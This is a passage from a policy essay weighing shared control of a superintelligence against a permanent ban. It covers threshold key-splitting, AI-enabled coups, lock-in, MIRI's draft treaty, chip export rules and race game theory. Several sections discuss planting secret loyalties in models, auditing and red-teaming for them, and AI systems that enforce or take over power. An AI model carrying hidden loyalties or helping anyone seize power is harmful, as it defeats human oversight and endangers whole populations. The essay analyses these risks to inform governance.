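Keeping the winner to the deal is harder, because a country with a decisive strategic advantage could break its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that credible commitments would be very difficult, but hope that AI could help, for instance by binding their automated armies to a treaty in a way that both countries could verify. That would work only as long as neither country could retrain its army. It would be safer if no country ever had sole command of a superintelligence.

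### Five keys

Suppose that five parties hold keys to a superintelligence, and that it obeys an order only if at least four of them approve. Each party has a 10% chance of being willing to join a usurpation, meaning an attempt to use the system to seize power illegitimately. If a single party held the system, the risk would be 10%. If the five decide independently, the chance that at least four would join is

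5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00046

or about 0.05%. The price is that any two parties can block a good decision as easily as a bad one. The table shows what happens with other rules, if each party has a 90% chance of approving a sensible proposal.

| Keys needed | Chance of enough usurpers | Chance that a sensible proposal passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | over 99.9% |
| 2 of 5 | 8% | over 99.9% |
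| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 99% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 92% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 59% |

Letting any one of five parties act alone is worse than having a single holder, because any of the five could go wrong. Requiring all five to agree protects very well against usurpers but would block about four in ten sensible proposals, perhaps including an urgent response to a pandemic.

MacAskill suggests encrypting the model's weights and splitting the decryption key by a well-established method called Shamir's secret sharing. Two points determine a straight line, and four points determine a cubic curve. So the designers choose a random cubic whose height at zero is the key, written as a number, and give each of the five parties one other point on the curve. Any four parties can reconstruct the curve and read off the key. Three can't, because for every possible key there is a cubic that passes through their three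 points.

This protects the weights only while they are encrypted. The parties have to decrypt them somewhere to run the system, and a government might then send troops into the building. The kill switches are partly meant to guard against this.

The assumption that the parties act independently is much less secure than the mathematics. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a crisis, such as a war, in which each party becomes 80% likely to join a usurpation, and that otherwise each is about 6% likely to join. Each party is still 10% likely to join overall, but the chance that at least four join is about 3.7%, eighty times the chance if they acted independently. If all five always made the same choice, it would be 10%, and the extra keys would add no protection.

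Real parties could easily have this much in common. Five allied democracies might fear the same enemy, go through the same wave of populism, or all ask the same superintelligence whether to approve its next order. Parties that distrust one another, such as the United States and China, would be less likely to collude, but they would also block more good decisions.

The parties could also bargain. If five parties hold equal shares of the benefits and four of them cut out the fifth, each of the four goes from 20% to 25%. They would be taking a large risk for a small gain, especially since each would have to worry about being cut out next.

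### A leader who ignores the rules

People who want a permanent ban can answer that formal rules won't restrain anyone who commands an obedient superintelligence. As Friederich pointed out, the system would not resist if a leader ignored the limits on its use.

Splitting control among several parties answers part of this objection. If a superintelligence takes orders only from four parties acting together, it has no more reason to obey a president acting alone than to obey anyone else. But it would not resist the four parties if they all agreed, or a single party that had secretly changed whom it obeys. Forethought also says its plan would let the United States "call the shots day to day", which would give that country's officials many opportunities to attempt such a change.

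In their report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson and colleagues propose ways to make such coups harder. Orders to large groups of military robots would need approval from several officials, and a court might be able to veto them. Several independent AI projects would supply the army, so that one corrupt supplier couldn't take it over. Separate human teams would control different stages of training, even after AI could do all the work. Developers would take a digital fingerprint of each model as soon as training ended and keep copies in several safe places, so that later tampering with the weights would leave evidence.

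Outside auditors with access to the model's internals and training data would look for hidden loyalties. A "red team" would try to steal an unguarded copy or plant a secret loyalty, to see whether a real plotter could. The AI would alert independent people if anyone asked it for help with a coup, which would give it a way to blow the whistle, something Hadshar worried it might lack.

Davidson and colleagues concede that a leader could order her staff to remove many of these protections. They reply that a government can't change its contract with a supplier by itself, and that powerful people who lose information or influence will object. They also think many usurpers would be opportunists who would seize power if it were easy but would not spend years dismantling safeguards first. This is plausible and would remove a good deal of the risk, but it is less reassuring about a determined president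 whose party controls the legislature.

The report also contains one of the better arguments against shared governance. Davidson and colleagues advise against merging AI development into a single project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. Nobody outside such a project would understand its systems well enough to audit them, and the project's own auditing AIs might have the same hidden loyalty they were meant to detect. The army and the government would also depend on one supplier for AI.

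MacAskill still wants a monopoly, at least for a while, because the project could then slow down at dangerous moments without a competitor overtaking it. Concentration of power is one of his main hesitations, and he says he has become more doubtful about an international project since he first proposed it. Plan A avoids some of the difficulty by keeping several companies in two countries, whose AIs would monitor each other.

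### Capturing the body

Shared governance could also fail even if everyone followed the rules, if the wrong people came to run it. MacAskill thinks a coalition of democracies is safer than a single democracy because few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so the typical member of the coalition won't. Like the five-key argument, this depends on the assumption that the members wouldn't all turn authoritarian at the same time.

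Someone would also have to interpret the rules. A natural solution is to train the AI to defer to a committee, much as officials defer to a court, but Davidson and colleagues warn that the committee could then stage a coup. If a supreme court announced today that it was taking over the legislature and the presidency, the army would probably ignore it, whereas an AI that deferred completely would help the committee take over. The researchers suggest training the AI to predict what the committee would decide in good faith, but they admit that this is less well defined and that letting the AI simply judge for itself would be dangerous. Their firmest advice is to test a huge number of strange cases in advance.

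No constitution solves this problem perfectly. But under divided command, refusing orders would be up to a handful of key holders, where it is now up to thousands of soldiers and officials, so it would matter a great deal who held the keys.

If all five key holders are governments, the arrangement protects them from one another but does little to protect their citizens. Four presidents might agree to let each other use the system however they liked at home. MacAskill's treaty includes promises not to use AI to persecute people, but only the members could enforce them. Giving some of the keys to courts, legislatures or opposition parties would be better. Davidson and colleagues take a step in this direction by recommending sharing information about the most powerful AI with legislators from all the major parties.

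Plan A eventually takes the final say away from people, choosing an autonomous superintelligence over an obedient one. Once people are very certain that AI is fully aligned, around 2040 in the scenario, governments hand it what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer". Presidents still make ordinary policy, but if one attempts a coup, the aligned AI controls the missiles and would refuse to help. This would strongly protect against capture, but nobody could take the power back if the AI turned out to be wrong.

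### Nowhere else to go

People can sometimes emigrate to escape a government they dislike, but nobody could escape a body that commanded the world's only superintelligence that way. Under MacAskill's plan, a country that insisted on training its own frontier models would lose access to AI-related trade, which might soon be most trade. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that superintelligence may be incompatible with democratic accountability, because it creates a source of power so great that it undermines the republican tradition of constraining rulers.

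Supporters of shared governance can reply that people can't leave the present world order either. A Fijian has no vote on American or Russian nuclear weapons and would still suffer from a nuclear war. On Pettit's view, people are free if they can effectively contest and control the power over them, even if they can't escape it. A body that two of its five members could stop, and that its subjects could vote out, would not have unchecked power, so the argument from power concentration would not apply to it.

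This is a good reply for people whose representatives hold a key. It offers nothing to the nine-tenths of humanity outside MacAskill's founding countries, who would live under power that only others could check. Distributing the keys more fairly would help them, but it would also make the countries now leading in AI less likely to agree.

### The Baruch Plan

Governments have tried to share control of a technology that seemed capable of giving one country world domination. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its representative at the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic activities and inspect the rest. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

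The American report behind the plan proposed spreading the authority's plants among many countries, an idea very similar to MacAskill's scattered data centres. If a government seized the plants on its territory, the seizure would warn other countries without giving that government a decisive lead over them.

The Soviet Union replied within days that countries should ban and destroy the bombs first. It would not give up its veto, and it expected America's friends to have a majority on the authority. The United States would not give up its bombs until inspections were in place, and it tested two more in the Pacific that July. In December the UN's atomic commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

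Opponents of shared governance can fairly say that this was a favourable case. The Second World War had just ended, everybody had seen what the bomb could do, and the leading country was offering to share. Yet neither side would go first, because whoever did would be vulnerable to the other if the deal failed.

However, the plan was proposed after the United States had won the race, so it did not test whether rivals could agree before anyone knew the winner. Its terms also let the United States keep its monopoly until the final stage. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to catch up. Stalin had spies inside that project and a programme of his own. Both governments thought they could do well without a deal, and the p² rule predicts that they won't reach one in that situation. The failure is strong evidence that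 sharing is difficult after one side has a lead, but weaker evidence about what rivals might agree to beforehand.

A deal that lasted for some years and then collapsed could be worse than none. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that if Plan A broke down and a race to superintelligence followed, the race would be much faster and more dangerous than if nobody had tried the plan. This matters a lot to someone who thinks the present race has a 10% chance of killing everyone, but little to someone who thinks that outcome is almost certain. Plan A acknowledges the problem and proposes "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", under which the chips would be destroyed if the agreement collapsed.

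### Where cooperation stands

No government has proposed a plan for AI as ambitious as the Baruch Plan. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called for global rules on AI, but those rules would cover AI that others build and wouldn't involve sharing command of a superintelligence.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and Meta, signed voluntary safety commitments. Each promised to say which risks from its most capable systems it would consider too severe to accept, but the companies set those limits themselves, and the commitments did not bind any government.

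Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, found little sign in June of an AI arms control agreement between the two superpowers. Every plan for shared governance needs at least one of them, and most need both. But the leading AI companies are still only months apart, so neither government can be sure that it would win the race to superintelligence. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right, a deal will be harder to reach once one government can be sure of winning.

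## Would the danger ever expire?

An agreement to share a superintelligence would have to hold for as long as the machine existed. In the earlier example of a system with five keys, the chance that at least four parties would join a usurpation was about 0.05%. If that were the chance every year, the chance of it happening at least once would be about 5% over a century and 39% over a thousand years. The case for a permanent ban depends on this accumulation of risk, because if the danger never goes away, any temporary ban would end while the danger remained.

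### Dangers that pass and dangers that stay

Bostrom distinguishes between the danger of being in a situation and the danger of getting into it. A state risk comes from being in a particular situation, so it grows with the time people spend there. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid, which is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because it has an extra year to do so. A transition risk comes from moving into a new situation, and doesn't generally depend on how long the move takes. (Bostrom's own term was "step risk". Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, credits "transition risk" to Toby Ord.)

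In these terms, Friederich sees misalignment mainly as a transition risk, which ends once alignment is solved, and misuse of an obedient system as a state risk.

But a state risk doesn't have to be permanent. People can leave a dangerous state, for instance by dismantling the system, if whoever controls it lets them. The danger can also shrink while they remain in it. The world has lived with nuclear weapons since 1945, but a typical year in the 1990s was surely less dangerous than 1962.

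### Adding up the years

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a holder abuses an obedient superintelligence catastrophically. The chance of at least one catastrophe within a century is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and it approaches 100% over longer periods. Friederich gives no yearly figure, but he similarly expects that a catastrophe would eventually happen.

Now suppose that courts, auditors and treaties keep getting better at restraining holders, so that the yearly chance falls by 5% each year, from 1% to 0.95%, then to about 0.9%, and so on. However many years you add, the sum never exceeds

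0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2

The chance that a catastrophe ever happens is slightly lower, about 18%, because the sum counts a future with two catastrophes twice.

| Yearly chance of catastrophic abuse | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 63% | over 99.99% | certain |
| Falls by 5% a year | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Falls by 5% a year to 0.1%, then stays there | 21% | 68% | certain |

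A risk that stops falling at 0.1% looks almost the same for the first century as one that falls forever. People living then might think they had solved the problem when they had only delayed it. A permanent ban needs an argument that the risk will stop falling, and that it will stop at a level too high to accept. Friederich's argument comes close to this, because each new holder of power is another chance to get a bad one. It is also hard to keep reducing the risk for a century. A decline of 5% a year means cutting it to a tenth of its original level after 45 years and a hundredth after 90.

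If institutions would improve just as fast without a superintelligence to practise on, then after fifty years of waiting the yearly risk would have fallen below 0.08%, and the total risk from then on would be about 1.5%. Waiting forever would remove only that 1.5%. But if people could learn to govern a superintelligence only by having one, waiting would not reduce the risk, and they would have to accept the 18% risk or never build it.

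A ban can also fail in any year because of cheating, a war or a change of government. With a 1% chance of failure each year, it would have a 63% chance of failing within a century. The risk may be higher, since Scott Alexander points out that arms control treaties tend to collapse within a few decades. If the yearly risk stays the same, a treaty with an even chance of failing within thirty years has about a 90% chance of failing within a century.

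Supporters of a permanent ban have to explain why people could keep making a ban more reliable but couldn't keep improving the restraints on whoever holds a superintelligence. They might answer that a broken ban is easier to repair than failed restraints. Inspectors who find a secret project may still be able to shut it down, but the victims of a tyrant with an obedient superintelligence might never be able to remove him.

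### Regimes that never fall

Lock-in occurs when nobody can reverse an arrangement of power or values. The worst tyrannies of the twentieth century didn't achieve it. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao.

In *What the Future Holds*, the economist Bryan Caplan quotes his own essay on totalitarianism, which asks whether totalitarian regimes were bound to be brief or whether the world was lucky. He thinks their survival depended mostly on succession. A regime lasts if its next leaders still believe in it, but while freer countries exist, it must either expose those future leaders to demoralizing foreign influences or fall behind its rivals. He concludes that the great technological danger is anything that helps solve the succession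 problem, and the great political danger is movement towards a world government.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) explains how AI might help a regime keep its power and its goals. An AI doesn't have to age or hand over to an heir. A regime could record its founding goals in an AI system and keep copies in many places, using error correction, which adds extra data so that a computer can detect and repair damage. When a new question came up, the regime could start a fresh copy, whose values had not had time to change, and ask it what to do. Many copies with different experiences could also vote, so that random changes in their values cancelled out. Loyal AI systems that far outnumbered everyone else could watch for anybody building a rival.

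They argue that an institution like this could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if it began with uncontested military and economic dominance. They are fairly sure that it could store its goals and fight off challengers, but less sure that an AI's values would stay the same as it learned about the world. A sufficiently cautious regime could forbid its systems to think about philosophy, or even stop technological progress. They claim that such a regime is feasible, but not that anyone is likely to build one.

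The condition about dominance matters because a single country that froze its own technology would be easy for its neighbours to overtake, so a tyranny that its own courts couldn't stop might still fall to a foreign army. Longer life might not help a dictator much, and would probably help less than an army that couldn't mutiny. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that the average dictator would have ruled for only four more years without ageing.

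A regime, whether a tyranny or a democracy, could last forever without being perfectly stable from the beginning if it steadily became more stable. Suppose it has a 10% chance of falling in its first year, and that chance shrinks by a tenth each year after that. It then has about a 36% chance of never falling.

### What a final mistake changes

If people live freely for a hundred years on average before a tyranny begins, and each tyranny lasts twelve years, as Hitler's did, then in the long run the world spends about 11% of its time under tyranny. If the first tyranny makes itself permanent, every later generation lives under it, even though the yearly risk of a tyranny beginning is the same.

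The risk of a locked-in tyranny is a strong reason to wait. People could still build a superintelligence after an extra decade of work on safeguards, and that work is worth much more because they couldn't undo the tyranny if the safeguards failed.

It isn't a reason to wait forever, because a ban that nobody could lift would also take away the choice. Lock-in could protect people as well. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a society might use it to preserve democratic decision-making or basic human rights. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance of locking in a tyranny and a 4% chance of locking in good protections against one. The chance that tyranny comes first is

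1 / (1 + 4) = 20%

and if the protections come first, the danger is over. Abuse would then be a state risk only until one or the other happened. Nobody knows whether good lock-ins are really four times as likely as bad ones, and a republican would want to know who could amend the protections. Finnveden and colleagues think it might be best to make an institution resistant to all change except through a few approved routes, such as democratic votes.

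### What people would lose

According to premise 6, whatever people lose by never building superintelligence does not outweigh the danger. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives reasons to doubt this. He compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from ageing or disease. He assumes that people alive now have about 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would mean living for about another 1,400 years. If the only alternative were never to build it, building it now would increase life expectancy as long as the chance of its killing everyone was below

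1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The power argument is about tyranny, which would change the calculation, because medicine that kept people alive for 1,400 years could also keep them under a tyrant for that long. If a year under the tyrant is as bad as a good year is good, the highest acceptable risk falls to about 49%. If it is ten times as bad, the limit is about 9%.

Bostrom also works out how long to wait if safety improves over time. The best delay is

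t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the chance of catastrophe from launching today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, m₀ is the yearly death rate now (1/40), and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). If p is 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best delay is about nine years, after which there is still a 32% chance of catastrophe. In this model it is best never to launch only in what Bostrom calls a "corner case", where the risk starts extremely high and hardly improves. People who want a permanent ban because of power think humanity is in that corner.

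The mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't imply any particular policy. The analysis counts only the interests of people who are already alive, and in a comment on the LessWrong copy of the paper, Bostrom says he wouldn't endorse that approach all things considered.

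The answer changes a great deal if future people count too. Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that every year of delay in developing very advanced technology means an enormous number of happy lives across the reachable universe are never lived. Yet he concluded that utilitarians should care about safety more than speed. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, a delay of a million years would use up only 0.1% of that time, so it would be worth accepting to reduce the risk of permanent catastrophe by one percentage point. But a permanent ban would give up every part of that future that depended on superintelligence. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord worries about humanity losing "everything we could become". A tyranny that never ended would be such a loss, and a comfortable world that had given up superintelligence forever might be a smaller loss of the same kind.

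A world without superintelligence also has state risks. Bostrom used to think they were low compared with the danger of the transition to AI, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of his 2014 book. He now expects them to rise as other powerful technologies appear. A yearly risk of 0.1%, from engineered pandemics for instance, adds up to 63% over a thousand years. In a talk reported by NTI, a nonprofit concerned with nuclear and biological threats, Ord proposed building institutions that can manage such risks, starting with funding of 1% of the world's output. If people can build such institutions, they might also be able to govern a superintelligence, although restraining whoever controls it could be harder.

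### How much tool AI could supply

A ban on superintelligence could still allow tool AI, which stays narrow or depends on human direction. Bostrom acknowledges that specialised AI might lead to effective treatments for ageing. Under his formula, if tool AI cut the death rate by 90%, the best delay in the example above would grow from nine years to 53, and the risk at launch would fall from 32% to about 3%. The best delay would grow without limit as tool AI came closer to saving as many lives as superintelligence could. Bostrom says that even if people stopped dying altogether, it could still be right to launch a superintelligence eventually if it would make life much better in other ways.

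He doubts that AI short of superintelligence would reduce deaths quickly, because new medicines need long clinical trials and must then reach patients worldwide. But trials would slow a superintelligence too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will speed up mathematics and computer science much more than drug development, because drug research requires slow and expensive experiments. The gap between tool AI and superintelligence may therefore be narrower in medicine than in other fields.

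Suppose tool AI could eventually do everything that superintelligence could, but took a century to do what superintelligence would do in a decade. A permanent ban would then only delay what humanity could achieve. That delay would be fatal for a woman who has cancer now, and she could reasonably object to it. Over thousands of years, though, the delay would be a small sacrifice to avoid an endless tyranny.

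Compared with building superintelligence much later, never building it would thus lose us only what tool AI could never do. Nobody can list those things with any confidence. They might include defending people against attacks too fast for human supervisors to follow. They might also include discoveries we can't imagine, which are unsatisfying to weigh but may account for most of the value.

### Binding people who aren't born yet

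In 1789, Thomas Jefferson suggested to James Madison that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. Madison replied that some debts also benefit later generations, such as those taken on to defend the country. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence could similarly argue that it protects later generations, who would be free to repeal the ban but could not remove a tyrant who had locked in his power.

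Later generations could in practice repeal almost any ban. If Congress passed Sanders's bill, a later Congress could repeal it with an ordinary law. The United States wrote the prohibition of alcohol into its constitution in 1919 and repealed it in 1933. In 1995, the members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely, but any member may leave with three months' notice, and in 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving.

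Some of the pressure to repeal a ban could come from the people with the most power. Binder observes that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take bigger gambles on AI than humanity as a whole should. A president with two years to live, for example, might gain another 1,400 years of life from lifting the ban.

A treaty without an end date doesn't have to rule out superintelligence forever, either. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI propose such a treaty, but according to Bostrom they also suggest creating genetically engineered geniuses to guide the world safely to superintelligence.

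On the other hand, Bostrom warns that a pause meant to be temporary could become a "permaban". He compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. It could happen even if nobody procrastinated, because the people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and by then a new group in the same position would have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition between developers would probably prevent this, but he worries about it more if a single international body controls the timing.

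"Never" and "not yet" could therefore produce the same law for a very long time, but they would affect preparation differently. A conditional ban would give governments a reason to design institutions that could hold a superintelligence and to test them on weaker AI. That work would look pointless under a permanent ban, or even like a plan to break the law. If a permanent ban failed after fifty years, people might face the 18% risk in the earlier example, when fifty years of preparation could have reduced it to 1.5%.

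A ban would be permanent only if later generations could not repeal it. AI might make that possible. Finnveden and colleagues include a ban on weapons of mass destruction among the goals that an AI-based institution could pursue for millions of years. But whoever ran that institution would have power that nobody else could check.

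## Would a permanent ban leave power less concentrated?

An AI that enforced a ban for millions of years is an extreme case, but any ban needs people with the power to enforce it. Friederich thought a ban would be hard to define, intrusive to enforce and useless against developers abroad, and warned that it could worsen the risks it was meant to reduce. So anyone who opposes superintelligence because of the power it would create has to show that a ban would create less.

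### What the inspectors could do

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the draft limits the number of calculations used to train a model, which inspectors can measure. Developers could train models freely below 10²² calculations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they would need on-site approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, according to MIRI's *Summary*. Training above 10²⁴ would be prohibited.

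Under the treaty, nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. (The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Police and intelligence agencies would look for existing chips by tracing sales, watching electricity use and listening to whistleblowers. Governments would also restrict research into better AI algorithms and interview the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do it. Countries that stayed out of the treaty would lose access to AI chips. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) considers punishments for violators that range from sanctions to destroying infrastructure.

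An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would run all this. Both would have to agree before the Council did anything new, and either could veto the technical staff. The head of the staff would serve a four-year term, renewable once, and the Council could dismiss him. If he thought delay would be dangerous, he could change the limits on chips, training and research alone, but only for 30 days unless the Council approved.

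### How they could abuse it

MIRI admits that governments could misuse some of these powers, such as tracking researchers and gathering AI chips in a few places. One clause that looks especially easy to misuse would have inspectors assume that any developer who broke the training limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence. Even a hospital that exceeded the limits without permission while training a model to read X-rays would fall under this suspicion. Honest courts could clear the hospital, but a government could use the clause to ruin a critic's company.

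A commenter on Miotti's essay in the magazine Persuasion argued more generally that attempts to abolish ultimate power often "recreate an ultimate authority somewhere else", because somebody has to decide what counts as superintelligence and who has broken the rules.

MIRI replies that the present path is much worse, because it would probably leave superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people. It suggests limiting the inspectors' power through narrow mandates, transparency and control by several countries. This is a good answer to anyone who prefers the present race, but it doesn't show that a ban would be better than shared governance. Supporters of a permanent ban need to show that, while MIRI doesn't, because its ban is conditional.

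The two vetoes would make it hard for the United States or China to use the inspectors against the other, but they would not protect Brazil. The two governments might also cheat together. A secret project to build superintelligence would be worth far more under a ban than it is now, because no competitor would be just a few months behind. Such collusion is the most serious way a ban could concentrate power, and the main protection against it is the two governments' distrust of each other.

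### A limit that keeps shrinking

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good AI with less computing power. MIRI cites an estimate that the amount required falls to a third each year. To keep preventing people from training the same AI, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall just as quickly. After five years the limit would be about a fifteenth of one H100, less than a good gaming graphics card provides, and after ten years it would be less than a phone provides. MIRI isn't sure that anyone could monitor people's home computers, and thinks it would be wrong to try.

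That is why it also proposes restricting research. But even occasional failures could undermine the restrictions, because a single advance can be large. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress. Even if the restrictions worked well and the computing power required fell by only 10% a year, the limit would still drop to a fifteenth of a chip after about 52 years. A moratorium of a few decades might end before then, but a permanent ban would have to either stop this research almost completely, forever, or give inspectors more and more to watch.

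### The chip rule of November 2026

The United States already controls other countries' access to computing power, and its latest rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that they know will provide a lot of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold, equivalent to about 758 H100s, is 47 times the one in MIRI's draft. Exporters also now need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying one headquartered in the United States. A Malaysian company may therefore need permission to buy chips that an American company in Malaysia can buy without it.

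Chinese developers felt the effects within days. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.AI has missed its November target for a new flagship model, partly because American companies have become better at stopping competitors from training on their models' answers. The new rule could push the release into 2027.

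American AI companies gain from this because their competitors will be slower. They may also get cheaper computing power. Asian data centres have been looking for American customers to replace their Chinese ones, and the price of renting one of Nvidia's advanced chips fell by about 7% in November, though rental prices can fall for other reasons. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes Chinese developers as under pressure from both the American government and their American rivals.

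The rule is not a ban on superintelligence and puts no limit on American AI. The Commerce Department bureau that issued it says the country wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate purposes, and that the bureau's own mission includes "continued U.S. strategic technology leadership" (BIS, 2026). It would be unfair to expect such a rule to spread power more evenly. It does show that controlling chips works quickly, and that a government with that control will probably use it to benefit its own country.

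One country's policy can also be unstable. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme in January 2025, and by May the Trump administration had announced that it would not enforce it. Chip limits also push companies towards research that a permanent ban would have to stop. For example, on 23 November Z.AI released a smaller model whose new design lets 750 billion parameters match the performance of two to three trillion.

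### Power under tool AI

A ban on superintelligence would leave a great deal of powerful AI in the world. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes forbidding systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and allowing AI that has only one or two of these, under human control. He would enforce this partly with security features built into chips to cap how much computing AI can use.

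He calls the ban the "first and most important step" against concentrated power, because it would stop AI from replacing people wholesale. He cites economic models in which automating parts of people's jobs raises wages until AI replaces the workers altogether and wages collapse. The best reason to think a ban would leave power less concentrated is that, if it kept the economy short of that point, governments and companies would still need people, who could strike, resign or refuse orders.

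How much a permanent ban would help depends on how many people must still work alongside tool AI. Aguirre wants humans to make the important decisions, but three officers with obedient drones might be able to do what once took a thousand soldiers. A plotter would then have to persuade only those three officers. Aguirre also expects AI to displace a huge number of workers over several years even with a ban, and to become better at manipulating people.

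Aguirre is sceptical that publishing models' weights would solve the problem, partly because free alternatives haven't stopped Microsoft, Apple and Google from dominating operating systems. He suggests several other remedies:

- governments or nonprofits could build AI for the public
- companies could pay the people whose data trains their models
- a public fund could own shares in AI companies and pay everyone dividends
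- AI assistants could have a legal duty to put their users' interests ahead of the provider's

The payments and dividends would make people richer, but they wouldn't give anyone a way to stop a government that had automated its police. A public AI could even make that government stronger. The loyal assistants are more promising because they would help people notice when a company or an official was cheating them. But someone would have to check that the assistants were loyal. Aguirre says that none of these remedies will appear by default and that powerful companies may resist them.

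### Would a ban freeze today's leaders in place?

Under MIRI's draft treaty, companies could keep using the models they already had and adapt them with up to 10²³ calculations for each round of further training. New developers could not train a model using more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek's R1 took. A start-up founded after the ban could therefore never legally train a model on the scale of R1, let alone the best models of 2026.

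Continued development might help the leading AI companies even more than a permanent ban would, though a ban appears to favor them. If AI took over AI research, a head start of a few months could become an overwhelming advantage. A ban that stopped all developers now would preserve today's much smaller gap.

A permanent ban would preserve it for a very long time, however, and the companies would keep earning money from it, as they would from a patent that never expired. A fair ban would have to deal with that, for example by requiring the companies to license their old models to competitors or hand them over to a public body. The draft does not try to make AI companies more equal, and a moratorium of ten or twenty years perhaps wouldn't need to.

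### Whether self-interest could hold a ban together

Friederich was mainly thinking of a ban by liberal democracies, which would leave everyone else free to continue. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* calls Miotti's proposed treaty "rather draconian" and notes that some countries may prefer their own worse AI to dependence on American technology. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that a few governments might be reckless enough to go ahead, and calls for strict enforcement against them. Enforcement would be much easier if the two strongest states wanted the ban out of self-interest.

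*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, including Aguirre, 2026) uses game theory to work out when two states would race to build superintelligence and when they would pause. Racing makes a state more likely to get superintelligence first, but a racer that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of it. A safe win is worth 1, and losing to a rival that stays in control is worth 1 − W. W, the winner's advantage, is 0 if coming second is as good as winning and 1 if the winner takes everything. If either state loses control, both lose C.

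A state will keep to a mutual pause if

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1

where q is the rival's chance of winning if both pause, and σ measures how uncertain the race is. The table shows the results for two equally strong states with σ at 0.1.

| Winner's advantage (W) | A mutual pause can hold if C is at least | A state should pause even if its rival races if C is at least |
|---|---|---|
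| 1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 0.7 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 2.95 |

If the winner takes everything, a pause holds only if each state thinks losing control would be at least 1.59 times as bad as a safe win would be good. When C lies between the two figures in a given row, either a mutual pause or a race can be stable, and the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other. A smaller prize makes a pause much easier to keep. Greater uncertainty also helps, since doubling σ lowers the threshold from 1.59 to 0.76.

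Inequality has the opposite effect. If one state has a 75% chance of winning everything, it will keep to a mutual pause once C reaches 0.29, but its weaker rival will do so only once C reaches 2.88, because it has more to gain by cutting corners. American chip controls might therefore make China less willing to pause, although they also reduce its ability to race.

Roussel and colleagues think governments have become more worried about losing control since 2023, and cite opinion polls, safety summits and new government institutes. This evidence shows that governments' estimates of C are probably rising, but not whether they are near the thresholds.

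The model supports the power argument less than its title suggests. Its moratorium is temporary, and a state that pauses can still win the race later. C also covers only the harm from losing control. If engineers solved alignment, as the power argument assumes, racing would no longer carry that risk, and each state would do better by racing whenever winning was worth anything. States might therefore keep a ban out of self-interest while superintelligence was uncontrollable, but abandon it once someone learned to control it.

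Inspections would then have to provide the missing incentive to comply. Suppose a state values the present balance of power at 0.5, a successful secret project at 1 and getting caught at 0. It should obey a permanent ban only if inspectors would catch at least half of all secret projects. If the state were unhappy with its position and valued the present balance at only 0.3, inspectors would have to catch at least 70%.

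### The prize as a reason not to race

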